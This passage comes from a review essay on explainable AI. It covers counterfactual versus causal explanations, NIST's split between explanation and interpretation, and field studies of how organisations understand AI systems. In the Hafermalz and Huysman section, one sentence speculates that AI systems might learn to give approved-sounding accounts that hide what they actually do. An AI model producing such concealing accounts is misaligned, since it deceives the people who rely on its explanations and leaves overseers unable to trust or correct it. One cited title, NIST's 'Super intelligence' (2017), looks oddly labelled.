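counterfactual:  full stomach     under the limit    (the facts)
                 empty stomach    over the limit     (the alternative)
```

People can work out the alternative from the causal statement, but they have to make an extra effort to do so.

Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, describes an eye-tracking experiment that supports this. Participants looked at four pictures while listening to a story about a flower shop. When they heard "if there had been roses there would have been lilies", they looked at a picture of roses and lilies. Within a few hundred milliseconds they also looked at the same picture with a cross through it, and then looked back and forth between the two. People who heard "if there are roses then there are lilies" tended to look only at the picture without the cross.

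A counterfactual could also be harder to use, because two possibilities take up more working memory than one. The choice of alternative matters too. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warned that not all counterfactuals are equally helpful and suggested that designers learn from the ones people create. When a drunk driver hits a man who has taken an unusual route home, people say that the driver caused the crash, but when asked how it could have been avoided, they tend to say that the man could have taken his usual route. Similarly, a bank that tells an applicant "you would have got the loan if you had asked for less" may be giving useful advice without identifying the main reason for the refusal.

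Programmers have developed over a hundred methods of generating counterfactual explanations. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) cites a review which found that fewer than a fifth of almost 120 papers on these methods tested how people understood the results.

### Helpful explanations and accurate predictions

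Celar and Byrne ran four experiments with an app like the one that judged Elliot. Participants first saw 16 people's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and stomach fullness, along with the app's decision about each person and an explanation for it. Some participants saw only counterfactual explanations, and others only causal ones. Participants rated how helpful each explanation was from 1 to 5. They then saw 16 new cases without decisions or explanations and, in the first experiment, predicted what the app would decide.

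Other participants used an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. It was the same app with units of alcohol relabelled as pH and the other features renamed. The cases followed the same logic, but people had no everyday knowledge to help them. In the last two experiments, the researchers reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so that drinking less, for example, put a person over the limit.

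In this table, accuracy means agreement with the app, even when the app was wrong. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| App's decisions | Participants' task | Accuracy, alcohol | Accuracy, chemicals | Explanations rated more helpful | Explanations that led to higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | predict the app | 66% | 56% | counterfactual | no difference |
| correct | decide for themselves | 63% | 57% | counterfactual, but not significantly | counterfactual |
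| reversed | predict the app | 42% | 52% | no difference | no difference |
| reversed | decide for themselves | 43% | 53% | no difference | no difference |

In the first experiment, 177 people found counterfactual explanations clearly more helpful than causal ones but predicted what the app would do no better with them. They rated each explanation as they read it, rather than from a vague impression at the end. None of the experiments included a group without explanations, so they cannot show how much either kind improved people's predictions. Byrne reports that, in studies of this sort, counterfactual and causal explanations improve predictions equally compared with no explanation.

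Counterfactuals had an advantage in the second experiment, where people imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Compared with causal explanations, counterfactuals increased accuracy by about 15 percentage points in cases where it was safe to go ahead, but reduced it by about 8 points where it was not. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more effect when it mentions the bad outcome, as a counterfactual does when the real outcome was good. But the same pattern would appear if counterfactuals had simply made people more willing to drive, without improving their understanding of the app.

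The experiments with reversed decisions are relevant to Yang and colleagues' assumption that people expect an AI to think as they do. Participants saw the alcohol app get all 16 cases wrong and rated its explanations as unhelpful. Yet they mostly predicted that it would decide new cases as their own knowledge suggested, and they were more confident than participants who predicted the chemical app's decisions. Celar and Byrne think that people may have still believed that the app was trying to reach the correct decision and could do so.

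A counterfactual can also change what people do without improving their predictions. Byrne describes experiments in which participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease and then learned that an AI recommended the other one. Between a fifth and a quarter of those who had made the usual choice switched to the AI's recommendation. When the AI added that the participant's choice would have led to a worse outcome in previous cases, between a third and nearly half switched. A matching causal explanation did not seem to have this effect. Participants could find the counterfactual persuasive without learning anything about how the AI had reached its recommendation.

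### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

Suppose a faulty version of the alcohol app ignores whether people had eaten and bases its decisions on how quickly they drank. In one town, nearly everyone either drinks slowly over a meal or quickly without one. The app explains its decision about Elliot with the counterfactual about an empty stomach. A user who believes this explanation will correctly predict the app's decisions for 95 of the next 100 people.

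The user's mental model matches the app's decisions for 95 of these 100 people, so the explanation was very successful by Yang and colleagues' standard. By Jacovi and colleagues' standard it has failed, or is at least unfinished, because the app's decisions about the other five contradict the user's mental model. If those five had never used the app, the explanation would have met this standard too. Byrne's account correctly describes the two possibilities the user now has in mind, a full stomach with one result and an empty stomach with the other. But the second possibility is false, because the app would have made the same decision about Elliot on an empty stomach. Only a test of faithfulness would reveal this without waiting for a customer whose result contradicts the user's mental model.

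Yang and colleagues could reply that congruence should cover every possible input, including people who eat but drink quickly. They would then have to decide how much each input counts, and their own results show how much this choice affects the score. If they had used only the 30 pictures that the AI labelled correctly, people with no explanation would have scored 86 percent. Those people would have seemed to understand the AI very well when they had only recognised the objects. Recent tests of language models' own explanations guard against this. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares predictions made with and without the explanation, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) instructs people to predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

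*Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a more demanding test, Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation, which would expose the faulty app sooner. The user in the example would try to get a different decision about Elliot by changing his stomach from full to empty, and would see that the decision stayed the same. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a wrong prediction shows that the mental model contains a mistake but may not show what the mistake is. The mistake is easier to find in this test because the user changes only one thing.

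Coherence also has a weakness, because a vague enough mental model is very hard to contradict. The office worker who thought the manager set the colour by hand could explain away almost any colour. Jacovi and colleagues want a mental model to support predictions about new cases, but a rule against contradictions does not ensure this. Researchers would also have to ask the explainee to predict the AI's answer before seeing it.

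Even someone who predicts every answer correctly may be wrong about how the AI produces them. One version of the alcohol app could calculate each person's blood alcohol level, while another looked up the same decisions in a large table. No one could tell them apart by testing inputs and outputs. A driver doesn't need to know which version they have, but an engineer does when the legal limit changes, because they would change one number in the first version but have to replace the whole table in the second.

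## Separating interpretation from explanation: the NIST report

A driver deciding whether to drive and an engineer changing the legal limit need to know different things about the alcohol app. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Broniatowski (2021) argues that engineers should treat these needs as separate requirements. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation tells people what the output means for their purposes and values. When a car's engine warning light comes on, the explanation is that the software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

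Broniatowski wrote the report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The argument rests on psychological research into how people understand numbers and texts.

### Exact detail and gist

Most of this research belongs to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed. In this theory, people form two kinds of mental representation of what they see or read. A verbatim representation preserves exact detail, such as a number. A gist is a simple representation of what the information means for a decision. People form the two in parallel rather than deriving the gist from the detail. When they decide, they prefer the least precise representation that still makes a meaningful distinction.

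Suppose a model trained on records of hourly rainfall estimates the chance of rain at a beach as 6.1342 percent. A beachgoer's verbatim representation contains that figure, while the gist is "essentially no chance of rain". This gist is categorical because it places the forecast in one of two categories, "essentially no chance" or "some chance". The beachgoer then applies a simple value, that a beach is fun only when it isn't raining, and decides to go.

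When every option falls into the same category, people need an ordinal gist, a judgement of "more" or "less", to choose between them. Broniatowski illustrates this with invented results for four programs that look for malicious accounts on a social media platform. Accuracy is the share of all accounts a program judges correctly, precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious accounts it flags.

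| Program | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 26.7% | 56.3% | 89.7% |
| Support vector machine | 73.2% | 100% | 71.6% |
| k-nearest neighbour | 52.4% | 83.4% | 63.7% |
| Logistic regression | 90.7% | 85.9% | 61.7% |

Half the accounts are malicious, so a coin toss would be right half the time. An expert therefore sees 52.4 percent as "essentially no" accuracy and rules out the third program. The first program scores even lower, but the expert knows that reversing all its answers would make it right 73.3 percent of the time, so it has "some" accuracy. The three remaining programs all fall in this category, so the expert compares them using the ordinal gist "more accurate" and favours logistic regression.

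Precision matters most for this task, because wrongly removing someone's account does more harm than missing a malicious one. A novice might therefore choose the program with 100 percent precision, but an expert would find that score "too good to be true", suspect a fault and choose logistic regression. For Broniatowski, a good gist therefore draws on background knowledge and does more than round a figure.

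The example also shows what a gist can miss. If half the accounts are malicious and Naive Bayes catches 89.7 percent of those, it classifies at least 44 percent of all accounts correctly, so an accuracy of 26.7 percent is impossible. The expert's insight about reversing the answers does not reveal this inconsistency, and only someone who checked the exact figures would notice it.

### A recommendation about antibiotics

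The report gives the example of a program that advises doctors on whether to prescribe antibiotics for nose and throat infections. The program multiplies each symptom by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. For one patient, it calculates a 5 to 10 percent chance that the illness is bacterial and recommends no antibiotics.

An explanation would list the program's weights and the patient's symptoms, such as fever, cough and swollen tonsils, and show how they produce the figure. An interpretation would tell the doctor that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, that they could cause unpleasant side effects, and that unnecessary use could harm other people by making bacteria resistant. The explanation is good if it correctly describes how the program works, while the interpretation has to relate the recommendation to what the program is for and what its users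 value.

Most of this interpretation concerns side effects and resistance, which would be the same even if the program had reached its figure by an absurd method. An interpretation can therefore be plausible, and even medically sound, without helping the doctor judge whether to trust the program.

People can also draw opposite gists from the same figure, so whoever writes the interpretation chooses which gist the doctor sees first. Broniatowski notes that an experienced doctor might decide it is "better to be safe than sorry" and prescribe the antibiotics anyway. This doctor sees "some chance" of a bacterial infection where the program's interpretation conveys almost none.

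### Mental models and frames in the theory

Broniatowski treats causal mental models as part of explanation rather than interpretation. Hoffman, Klein and others had argued that explaining a system means giving someone a mental model of what causes its outputs. Broniatowski agrees that such a model helps people understand a mechanism, but argues that they still have to interpret it before they can make a decision. Jurors, for example, build a causal story from the evidence and then have to match it to one of the available verdicts. A causal story is distinct from the gist, though it can make the gist easier to find.

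This challenges the step in the DARPA scheme from a better mental model to better performance. A doctor could have a perfect mental model of the antibiotics program and still not know whether 5 percent is low enough to withhold treatment.

Fuzzy-trace theory also differs from the schema theories behind interpretive frames. If people remembered everything by fitting it into an existing frame, they would lose details the frame doesn't need, but they can often recognise such details later. The rival view, that meaning comes only from things that often occur together, also failed some experiments. Broniatowski argues that people show both patterns because they keep gist and detail separately. The report presents fuzzy-trace theory as simpler and more predictive than its competitors, but much of the work it cites for this is by Reyna, Brainerd and Broniatowski.

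### What experts and other users need

Within their own fields, experts rely on gist more than novices do. NASA engineers, for instance, sort decisions about launching cargo into "costly" and "costless". Expert tennis players tend to justify their play by the goals of the game, whereas novices focus on how they move. Doctors can also choose the right treatment even when they get the underlying probabilities wrong.

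People differ in their mathematical skill and in how much they enjoy mental effort, and both affect how much detail they use. The report cites work by Hoffman and colleagues in which people with a computer science background were more likely to find a system useful and trustworthy if they understood how it worked. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability will suit everyone, though researchers might be able to define one for each audience.

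The research on experts is weaker support for giving gists to everyone else. An expert's gist comes from years of experience with similar cases, including the exceptions. A novice who gets the same gist from a program has the conclusion but not the experience that would help them recognise an exception.

### LIME, SHAP and simple models

By this standard, feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP provide neither an explanation nor an interpretation. LIME describes a different, simpler model whose results only correlate with those of the original. In one example, a program misclassified a husky as a wolf, and LIME highlighted the snow in the background. A developer who knows how the animals differ can infer that the program has learned the wrong thing, but the highlighting doesn't show how the program would classify a husky on grass. SHAP has the same limitation because its scores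 don't indicate where they stop applying. Broniatowski concludes that people must explain or interpret the output of these tools for themselves.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had instead proposed using simple models for important decisions rather than approximating complicated ones. Broniatowski objects that such models are simple only to people with the right training. In one case, a model of pneumonia patients associated asthma with lower risk. Medical experts worked out that hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment helped them. Knowing this helps a developer repair the model but may not help a doctor choose a treatment.

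Broniatowski argues convincingly that simple models are not interpretable to everyone, but also denies that they are explainable on their own, because they show correlations rather than causes. The second claim conflicts with the antibiotics example, where a simple model's weights were the explanation. The pneumonia model lowered its risk estimate because a patient had asthma, even though asthma does not protect against pneumonia. Under the report's definition, an explanation has to describe what caused the model's output, not what caused the patient's recovery.

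### From the report to NIST's framework

NIST later used the distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or use AI. An intermediate draft, *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), still contained much of the psychology. The final definitions are in the framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

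| | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski, April 2021 | an accurate description of the mechanism that led to an output | relating the output to the system's purpose and to users' goals, values and preferences |
| NIST draft, October 2021 | how the user thinks the model works, such as what output to expect for a given input | whether the user can tell if the model serves its purpose and what its output implies for their decisions, typically in simple categories linked to values |
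| NIST framework, January 2023 | "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" | "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes" |

The main contrast remained, but the final definition of interpretability no longer mentions users' values or simple categories, only the purposes the system was designed for. A landlord's screening program is designed to help the landlord avoid bad tenants, which may have little to do with what a rejected applicant wants to know.

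NIST also says that organisations can manage poor explainability by describing how a system works in terms that suit the user's role, knowledge and skill. They can often address poor interpretability by telling people why the system made a particular prediction or recommendation. A company could easily read the second suggestion as a request for SHAP scores, which do not count as an interpretation under the 2021 report. The chapter refers readers to that report but does not discuss gist itself.

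The 2023 definitions are still current. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main page on the framework, states that a revision is under way, but no revised version appears to have come out. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's overview page on AI, still listed the framework after an update on 30 September 2026. The online edition, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), notes that a White House plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which appears in the two definitions.

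### Rival meanings of the same two words

*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two terms differently. It defines an explanation as a process of describing facts in a way that helps a person understand something related to those facts. These are low-level facts about the model, such as its weights or how strongly its output responds to a change in one pixel. It defines interpretation as "the assignment of meaning (to an explanation)". For example, if a method gives high scores to the pixels on a chicken's beak, people might interpret this as a sign that the model recognised the chicken correctly.

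In this scheme, interpretation requires an existing explanation. In Broniatowski's sense, however, the beachgoer who reads the forecast and decides that it won't rain has interpreted an output without receiving any explanation. The two approaches also differ on LIME. Palacio and colleagues accept its weights as the product of an explanation, provided nobody interprets them as causes.

NIST and Palacio and colleagues even use the words "what", "how" and "why" differently. NIST assigns "what" to transparency, "how" to explainability and "why" to interpretability. For Palacio and colleagues, "what" is the information that goes into and comes out of an explanation method, "how" is the method's procedure, and "why" is the causal meaning of the result, if it has one. Two teams that promise to report "why" a model made a decision could therefore report different things.

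The explainee also matters less in the handbook. Palacio and colleagues consider matching the explainee's mental model desirable but not essential. They argue that a good match speeds up understanding but should not change the interpretation. In Broniatowski's account, an interpretation depends on the user's background knowledge and values, so two users can correctly interpret the same output in different ways.

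Rudin treats interpretability as a property of the model. A model is interpretable if its form is restricted to make it useful to someone or to respect knowledge of the subject, such as that a risk can only rise with a larger dose. For Rudin, an explainable model is a black box with a second model added to explain it. Dam and colleagues, whom the handbook quotes, instead treat explainability as how well a human observer can understand the reasons for a decision. Biran and Cotton define interpretability in almost the same words.

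### Whether the psychology requires the split

Fuzzy-trace theory can't settle this dispute, because it separates exact detail from gist and not mechanism from meaning. Broniatowski connects the two distinctions by arguing that explanations are closer to verbatim representations, while conceding that they aren't necessarily verbatim themselves. But people can have a gist of a mechanism, and they can think about the consequences of a decision in great detail. The antibiotics program could provide all four combinations:

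| | Exact detail | Gist |
|---|---|---|
| How the program reached its output | the weight of each symptom and the sum | "it goes mostly by the tonsils" |
| What the output means for the decision | the probability of each benefit and side effect | "antibiotics won't help and might hurt" |

The engineering research in the report also suggests more than two levels. Jens Rasmussen, who studied how engineers think about complex systems such as power plants, described these systems as a ladder of functions. The report applies the ladder to a loan program. The top level is the program's purpose, which is to recommend loans, followed by the calculation of a credit score, the neural network that performs the calculation, and the computer. People move down the ladder to find out how a function is carried out and up to find out why. The credit score is how the program recommends a loan and also why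 it runs the neural network, so a statement about the score can be an explanation or an interpretation, depending on the question.

The psychology is therefore consistent with NIST's split but does not require it. The split is still useful for testing, because checking the explanation would not reveal a problem with the interpretation, or vice versa. A doctor can have an accurate list of weights and not know what to do, or may know what to do without knowing whether the program works properly.

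Treating interpretation and explanation as separate requirements is risky when someone needs a reason that is both meaningful and faithful. In the report's other long example, a program rejects a rental applicant, and the interpretation is that they seem risky because they have no rental history. Broniatowski points out that this tells the applicant how to improve their chances. But if the program really relied on their postcode, they could spend a year building a rental history and be rejected again. US credit rules, which the report cites as a reason for defining the terms, require lenders to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An interpretation alone would not meet that requirement, and a page of weights would help few applicants.

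The report offers little direct evidence of how gist works with AI output. In one experiment it cites, a transparent model with few features did not help people make better predictions, and may have made them worse at correcting its mistakes because they had too much information. Preliminary data from another study suggested that a leading explanation method did not help people retrieve the right number, although a more accurate AI did. These results show that detail can fail to help, but not that a gist would have done better.

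Broniatowski also cites findings that emphasising the gist when presenting information increases trust, confidence and understanding. Some of this work is about medical risks, such as how explanatory images affect people's perception of a treatment. Specialists in risk communication can agree on the right message before anyone sees it, but an AI system produces a new output for each case, and some of its outputs are wrong. Broniatowski leaves open whether software could generate suitable gists automatically or would need experts to check them.

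Greater trust is an advantage only when the output is trustworthy. Suppose the antibiotics program doesn't check whether a patient is unusually susceptible to bacterial infection. A doctor told only that antibiotics won't help can't see the omission, but a list of the symptoms the program considered might reveal it. To find out whether gist is useful here, researchers would have to compare doctors who receive the gist, the mechanism, or both, and include cases where the program's advice is wrong.

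## When groups in an organisation understand the same system differently

In Broniatowski's account, two people can interpret the same output differently because they have different knowledge and goals. Departments in an organisation often differ in this way. The people who install a system, the managers who pay for it and the employees who have to work with it learn about it in different ways and may want different things explained.

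Orlikowski and Gash use the term *technological frame* for the part of people's frames that concerns technology, including their beliefs about why the organisation has a system and what will happen when people use it. A technological frame therefore covers more than a mental model of how the system works.

Two groups have congruent frames if the frames have categories in common (similar structure) and the groups hold similar views within those categories (similar content). The frames do not have to be identical. For example, managers may expect a new system to transform the business, while staff think it is only meant to speed up and control their work. Both frames include a category for the system's purpose, but the groups disagree within it, so their frames are incongruent.

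Schrills and Franke also write about congruence, but they compare a user's mental model with the system itself. Orlikowski and Gash compare one group's frames with another's, so two groups can have congruent frames and both be wrong about the system.

### Groupware in a consulting firm

Orlikowski and Gash expected incongruent frames to cause difficulties and conflict. They illustrated this with a study of Alpha, their name for a consulting firm with more than 10,000 employees. The firm had bought Notes, groupware for e-mail, online discussions and shared databases, so that consultants in different offices would stop solving the same problems separately.

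The fieldwork took place in one large office from February to June 1991, beginning about five weeks before the installation. It included 91 interviews of about an hour each, 59 with consultants and administrators and 32 with technologists, as well as observation of meetings and training classes. Orlikowski and Gash sorted what people said and did into categories that the material itself suggested, and arrived at three. Of seven broader categories that they had earlier drawn up from published research, only two appeared in the Alpha material. These are the three they found:

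| Category | Technologists | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the technology (what it is) | a breakthrough whose value was obvious | "big email", perhaps a new spreadsheet, or no idea |
| Technology strategy (why the firm bought it) | to transform the firm's service to clients | to make existing work a little faster, or for no good reason |
| Technology-in-use (how people will use it, and with what results) | easy to learn, with no new problems of confidentiality or data quality | hard to learn without better training, and risky for confidential or unreliable information |

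The head of technology had decided within an hour of seeing Notes that it was revolutionary. He had it installed as fast as possible, without a pilot, because he believed its value depended on how many people had it. With limited staff and money, the technologists put installation ahead of training and assumed consultants would work out the rest. Their video and workbook dealt almost entirely with how to operate the program. One user wanted training that followed a consulting manager through a typical day and showed where Notes would help.

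Consultants who used Notes mostly sent e-mail and transferred files, and few shared their expertise through it. The technologists actively used its discussion databases to exchange solutions to technical problems.

The study is good evidence that the two groups understood Notes differently, though the technologists had had much longer to learn it. It is weaker evidence that the difference in frames caused the disappointing results. Alpha promoted consultants or pushed them out, and billed clients for their time. One manager had worked 600 hours of overtime that year and did not want to spend more time on Notes. Consultants in this position might understand exactly what the shared databases were for and still not contribute to them.

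Orlikowski and Gash accept that rewards and career structures matter too. They advise managers to distinguish incongruence caused by a lack of information from incongruence caused by political differences. A better explanation could correct the belief that Notes was a spreadsheet, but it would not give consultants competing for promotion a reason to share what they knew.

### A popular idea that few researchers tested

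In *Making Sense of Technological Frames*, Davidson and Pai reviewed how other researchers had used the concept. In July 2003 they found 52 publications that cited Orlikowski and Gash, but only five of these had analysed technological frames. Further searches found three conference papers, bringing the total to eight studies. Six of the eight described frames at a single point in time, so they could not show how frames change.

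The studies also used different categories, although some overlapped. This fits Orlikowski and Gash's warning that frames depend on their setting, but it makes the findings hard to compare. One of the eight measured incongruence by having each group rate the same list of problems with a mapping system, but it did not check whether larger differences went with worse outcomes. Another proposed that incongruence had made users dissatisfied with computer support, but its analysis did not establish this.

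Davidson and Pai therefore criticise researchers for assuming that incongruence is harmful. They cite research on organisations in which differences between people's frames sometimes had no effect or even helped. Such differences could also help with AI. If a hospital's doctors are more suspicious of a diagnostic program than the engineers who built it, they may catch errors that the engineers would miss. An explanation that persuaded the doctors to adopt the engineers' view would increase congruence but could make patients less safe.

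### Who explains what to whom

In *Please Explain*, Hafermalz and Huysman (2021) examined explainable AI from an organisational perspective. They compared DARPA's plans with ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. DARPA's diagram showed a single unspecified user with a task, while the guidelines focused mostly on society. Neither contained much about the workplaces where people would use the explanations.

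In their essay, they ask who the "user" is and give four possible answers. An engineer needs technical detail to improve the system. A radiologist might want a second opinion to discuss, but could be at risk of losing work to the system. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how to get a different decision next time, and may not know that an AI was involved. A driver whose routes and pay are set by an algorithm may want to know what they can do if they disagree with it.

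Explanations also vary in purpose. They might hold an organisation to account, help employees learn, or let people and software work together. Hafermalz and Huysman suggest that they might also make people accept a technology. A company could then judge an explanation a success because it reassured people, whether or not it was accurate.

Hafermalz and Huysman also ask when an explanation comes into existence. Engineers can find one in the rules of an older program before it runs, much as an employee can look up a company's written policy. With a trained model, somebody usually has to construct the explanation afterwards. Expecting to be asked for an explanation can change how people build the system, and Hafermalz and Huysman wonder whether systems might learn to produce accounts that people approve of but that conceal what the systems actually do.

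The essay raises these questions without testing any answers. Its most useful observation for defining explanation is that, under the European guidelines, explanations should cover more than the system's decisions. They should also cover how far the AI shapes an organisation's decision-making and why the organisation uses it. Both topics belong to Orlikowski and Gash's category of technology strategy, and a feature attribution cannot explain them.

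### Radiologists who disagreed with an AI

Hafermalz and Huysman's radiologist appears in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, a field study by Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022). Over ten months, the researchers spent more than 500 hours in three departments of a large American teaching hospital, where they watched 40 radiologists and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses.

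Each department had its own AI tool. Radiologists first made their own judgment and then looked at the tool's result, which came without reasons. In all three departments the two disagreed in most of the cases observed, and the radiologists became less certain as a result. They then reacted in different ways:

| Diagnosis | Evidence and working conditions | Usual response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
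| Lung cancer | detailed CT scans that radiologists could scroll through and adjust | examined the area again and regularly changed their judgment |
| Breast cancer | mammograms, with over 100 patients a day and under three minutes for each on average | glanced at the area and dismissed the result |
| Bone age in children | one X-ray of the hand, compared with pictures in a textbook | looked at the same pictures again and rarely changed their judgment |

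Lebovitz and colleagues call what the lung radiologists did "AI interrogation practices", the ways experts relate an AI's conclusion to their own. In one case, the tool marked three areas that a radiologist had not flagged. He zoomed in on each, decided two were nodules (small growths that can be cancerous) and rejected the third.

The radiologists using the bone-age tool had less information about how it worked. They gave ages in whole years, while the tool gave results such as 11 years and 8 months, and they could not see how such precision could be justified. They argued about whether it based its results on the wrist or the fingers. The algorithm behind the tool could have produced saliency maps showing which area it used, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

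Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only one department questioned its tool in this way. The lung radiologists thought the tool found things they missed, they were under less time pressure than the breast radiologists, and their scans gave them more to examine than a single X-ray would. The researchers conclude that opacity arises partly from how people use a tool.

The comparison does not fully support this conclusion. The departments had different tools, images and diseases, so the study cannot show that the same tool is opaque to one group and clear to another. All three groups found their tools opaque. When the software marked an area, the lung radiologists looked at the patient's scan again and decided whether the software was right. They made good use of its results without an explanation of why it had marked the area. The researchers did not have the long-term health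 records needed to tell whether this led to better diagnoses.

The study leaves open how much hospitals should invest in explanations. *Critical Engagement* (2025), an article on transparency in healthcare, argues that designers should let medical staff see how a model reaches its recommendations so that staff can question them. Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar prefer a clearer division of labour between AI systems and radiologists, according to *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Radiologists would then have fewer disagreements with an AI to settle, but someone would still have to understand the system well enough to decide which cases to give it.

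### Police staff who translated predictions

Organisations can also appoint people to explain a system to others. Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, followed a group of intelligence officers in the Dutch police for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. Waardenburg also published the study as an article co-written with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022).

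The police had developed the Crime Anticipation System, a program that divided the country into small squares and predicted where and when crimes such as burglary were likely in the coming week. Data scientists built it, and local police managers were supposed to use it to decide where to send patrols. The intelligence officers' job was to translate its predictions for these managers.

They began as messengers who passed on lists of predictions. When this did not work, they became interpreters and tried to learn more about the program and police work. They learned what the managers needed but never how the program reached its predictions. Finally, they became what Waardenburg calls curators and replaced the program's predictions with their own judgments.

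The program used logistic regression, a weighted sum like the one in Broniatowski's antibiotics program, with 47 factors such as average house price and time since the last burglary. The method is simple, but Waardenburg reports that even the data scientists could not follow the predictions in practice, because the program processed so much data, made so many predictions and rebuilt its model automatically every week.

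The organisation was probably as much of an obstacle as the mathematics. The data scientists could presumably have listed the factors that contributed most to one square's prediction. But they worked in a different building from the intelligence officers, e-mailed them occasionally and met them about twice a year. They also saw no need to be close to daily police work. The managers thought the program was too complex to deal with directly and trusted the intelligence officers to do it for them.

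Suppose an intelligence officer recommends patrols in a marked square because a known burglar has just left prison. The release may be an excellent reason to send a patrol, but it cannot explain why the program marked the square, because the data scientists had left out information about individuals to prevent profiling. A manager who thought it did would form a false mental model of the program and might expect the next burglar's release to affect its predictions.

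### Limits in place of an explanation

Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, studied a public-sector organisation that wanted to use AI models it could not explain. They describe its solution as *envelopment*, a term from robotics. Lines on a factory floor mark how far a robot's arm can reach, and people stay outside them, so the robot can work safely without understanding everything around it.

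An organisation can put similar limits around software by choosing its training data carefully, restricting its tasks and inputs, and controlling what happens to its outputs. Asatiani and colleagues argue that these limits let an organisation benefit from a more accurate model even if nobody can explain it. Hafermalz and Huysman point out, however, that Rudin has called the trade-off between accuracy and explainability a myth.

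Asatiani and colleagues stress that an organisation's stakeholders can have sharply contrasting demands. Knowing a system's limits can meet some of them. Suppose an agency's neural network flags application forms that may lack a valid signature, and a clerk checks every flagged form. The clerk needs to know which kinds of form the network can read, and a manager needs to know how many unsigned forms get through. Neither needs a description of the network's calculations. Envelopment makes it safer to do without an explanation, but applicants whose forms keep being flagged will still want to know what about their signatures causes this, and they can't learn that from the network's limits.

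### Whether explanation is work between groups

These studies suggest defining explanation as work that people do between groups. A heatmap, a manual or a list of weights would only be material for that work, and the same artefact could explain a system to one group but not to another.

The claim about artefacts is almost certainly true, but it does not depend on the rest of the definition. Merry and colleagues' definition already allows for it by including the audience. The field studies add only indirect evidence, because none of the researchers gave the same explanation to two groups and compared what they learned. In Alpha, the groups understood the same software differently, while in the hospital each group had different software.

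The police study is a problem for the claim that explanation is work between groups. The intelligence officers did this work for years and ended up giving managers recommendations that suited them. If the work were the explanation, they would have explained the Crime Anticipation System very well. Yet they didn't know how the system made its predictions, which they had started to replace. To describe what went wrong, we need a separate requirement that an explanation be faithful to the system.

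Explanation can also happen without a second group. An engineer who traces a robot's strange route to one wrong line in its planning model has explained the route, even if nobody else hears about it. The engineer did rely on tools and notations that other people made, but so does almost everyone who works in an office. If a supporter of the definition counted those people as a second group, the definition would no longer distinguish explaining from other office work.

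The studies are more convincing as descriptions of when explanations succeed. People need time to examine a result, other evidence to compare it with, contact with someone who knows the system, and a reason to care. A designer who tests an explanation on volunteers in a laboratory may provide all of these without noticing, so the same explanation can fail in a clinic with three minutes for each patient.

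Technological frames also widen the range of things people may want explained. The mental-model proposals mostly concern how a system works or what it will do next. Alpha's consultants wanted to know why the firm had bought Notes and who would see what they wrote in it, which even a perfect account of the software's code would not have told them.

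## Defining interpretability by how people make sense of events

When Alpha introduced Notes, many consultants decided it was "big email" and went on working as before. Karl Weick, an organisational researcher at the University of Michigan, spent much of his career studying how people reach conclusions like this. Some researchers now want to define interpretability using his theory, since people may make sense of an AI's output in much the same way.

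### Weick's theory of sensemaking

People usually fit a surprising event into a frame using only a few of the event's details. Weick (2020), in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, quotes a definition of sensemaking as "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". People often act first and work out afterwards what they were doing.

People's actions also change the situation they are trying to understand. In Weick's example, intensive care doctors may predict that an extremely premature baby will die and therefore withdraw life support. This makes the death more likely, and nobody can find out whether the baby would otherwise have survived.

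He also cites the case of two fighter pilots who shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, who analysed the incident, stopped asking why the pilots had decided to fire and instead asked what they thought was happening. He came to believe that he could have made the same mistake in their place.

Weick pays more attention than Klein does to the influence of a person's colleagues, self-image and earlier actions. *Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1995) lists seven properties of sensemaking, and the proposal for AI takes one claim from each.

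### A doctor with an explanation on the screen

*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical doctor whose hospital has bought software that predicts diagnoses from symptoms, family history and other information. The doctor wants to know why the software predicted a particular diagnosis, and may have to tell the patient why they did or did not follow it. A tool such as LIME or SHAP shows which inputs mattered most for this patient and which usually matter. The doctor can also change the inputs and see what happens to the prediction.

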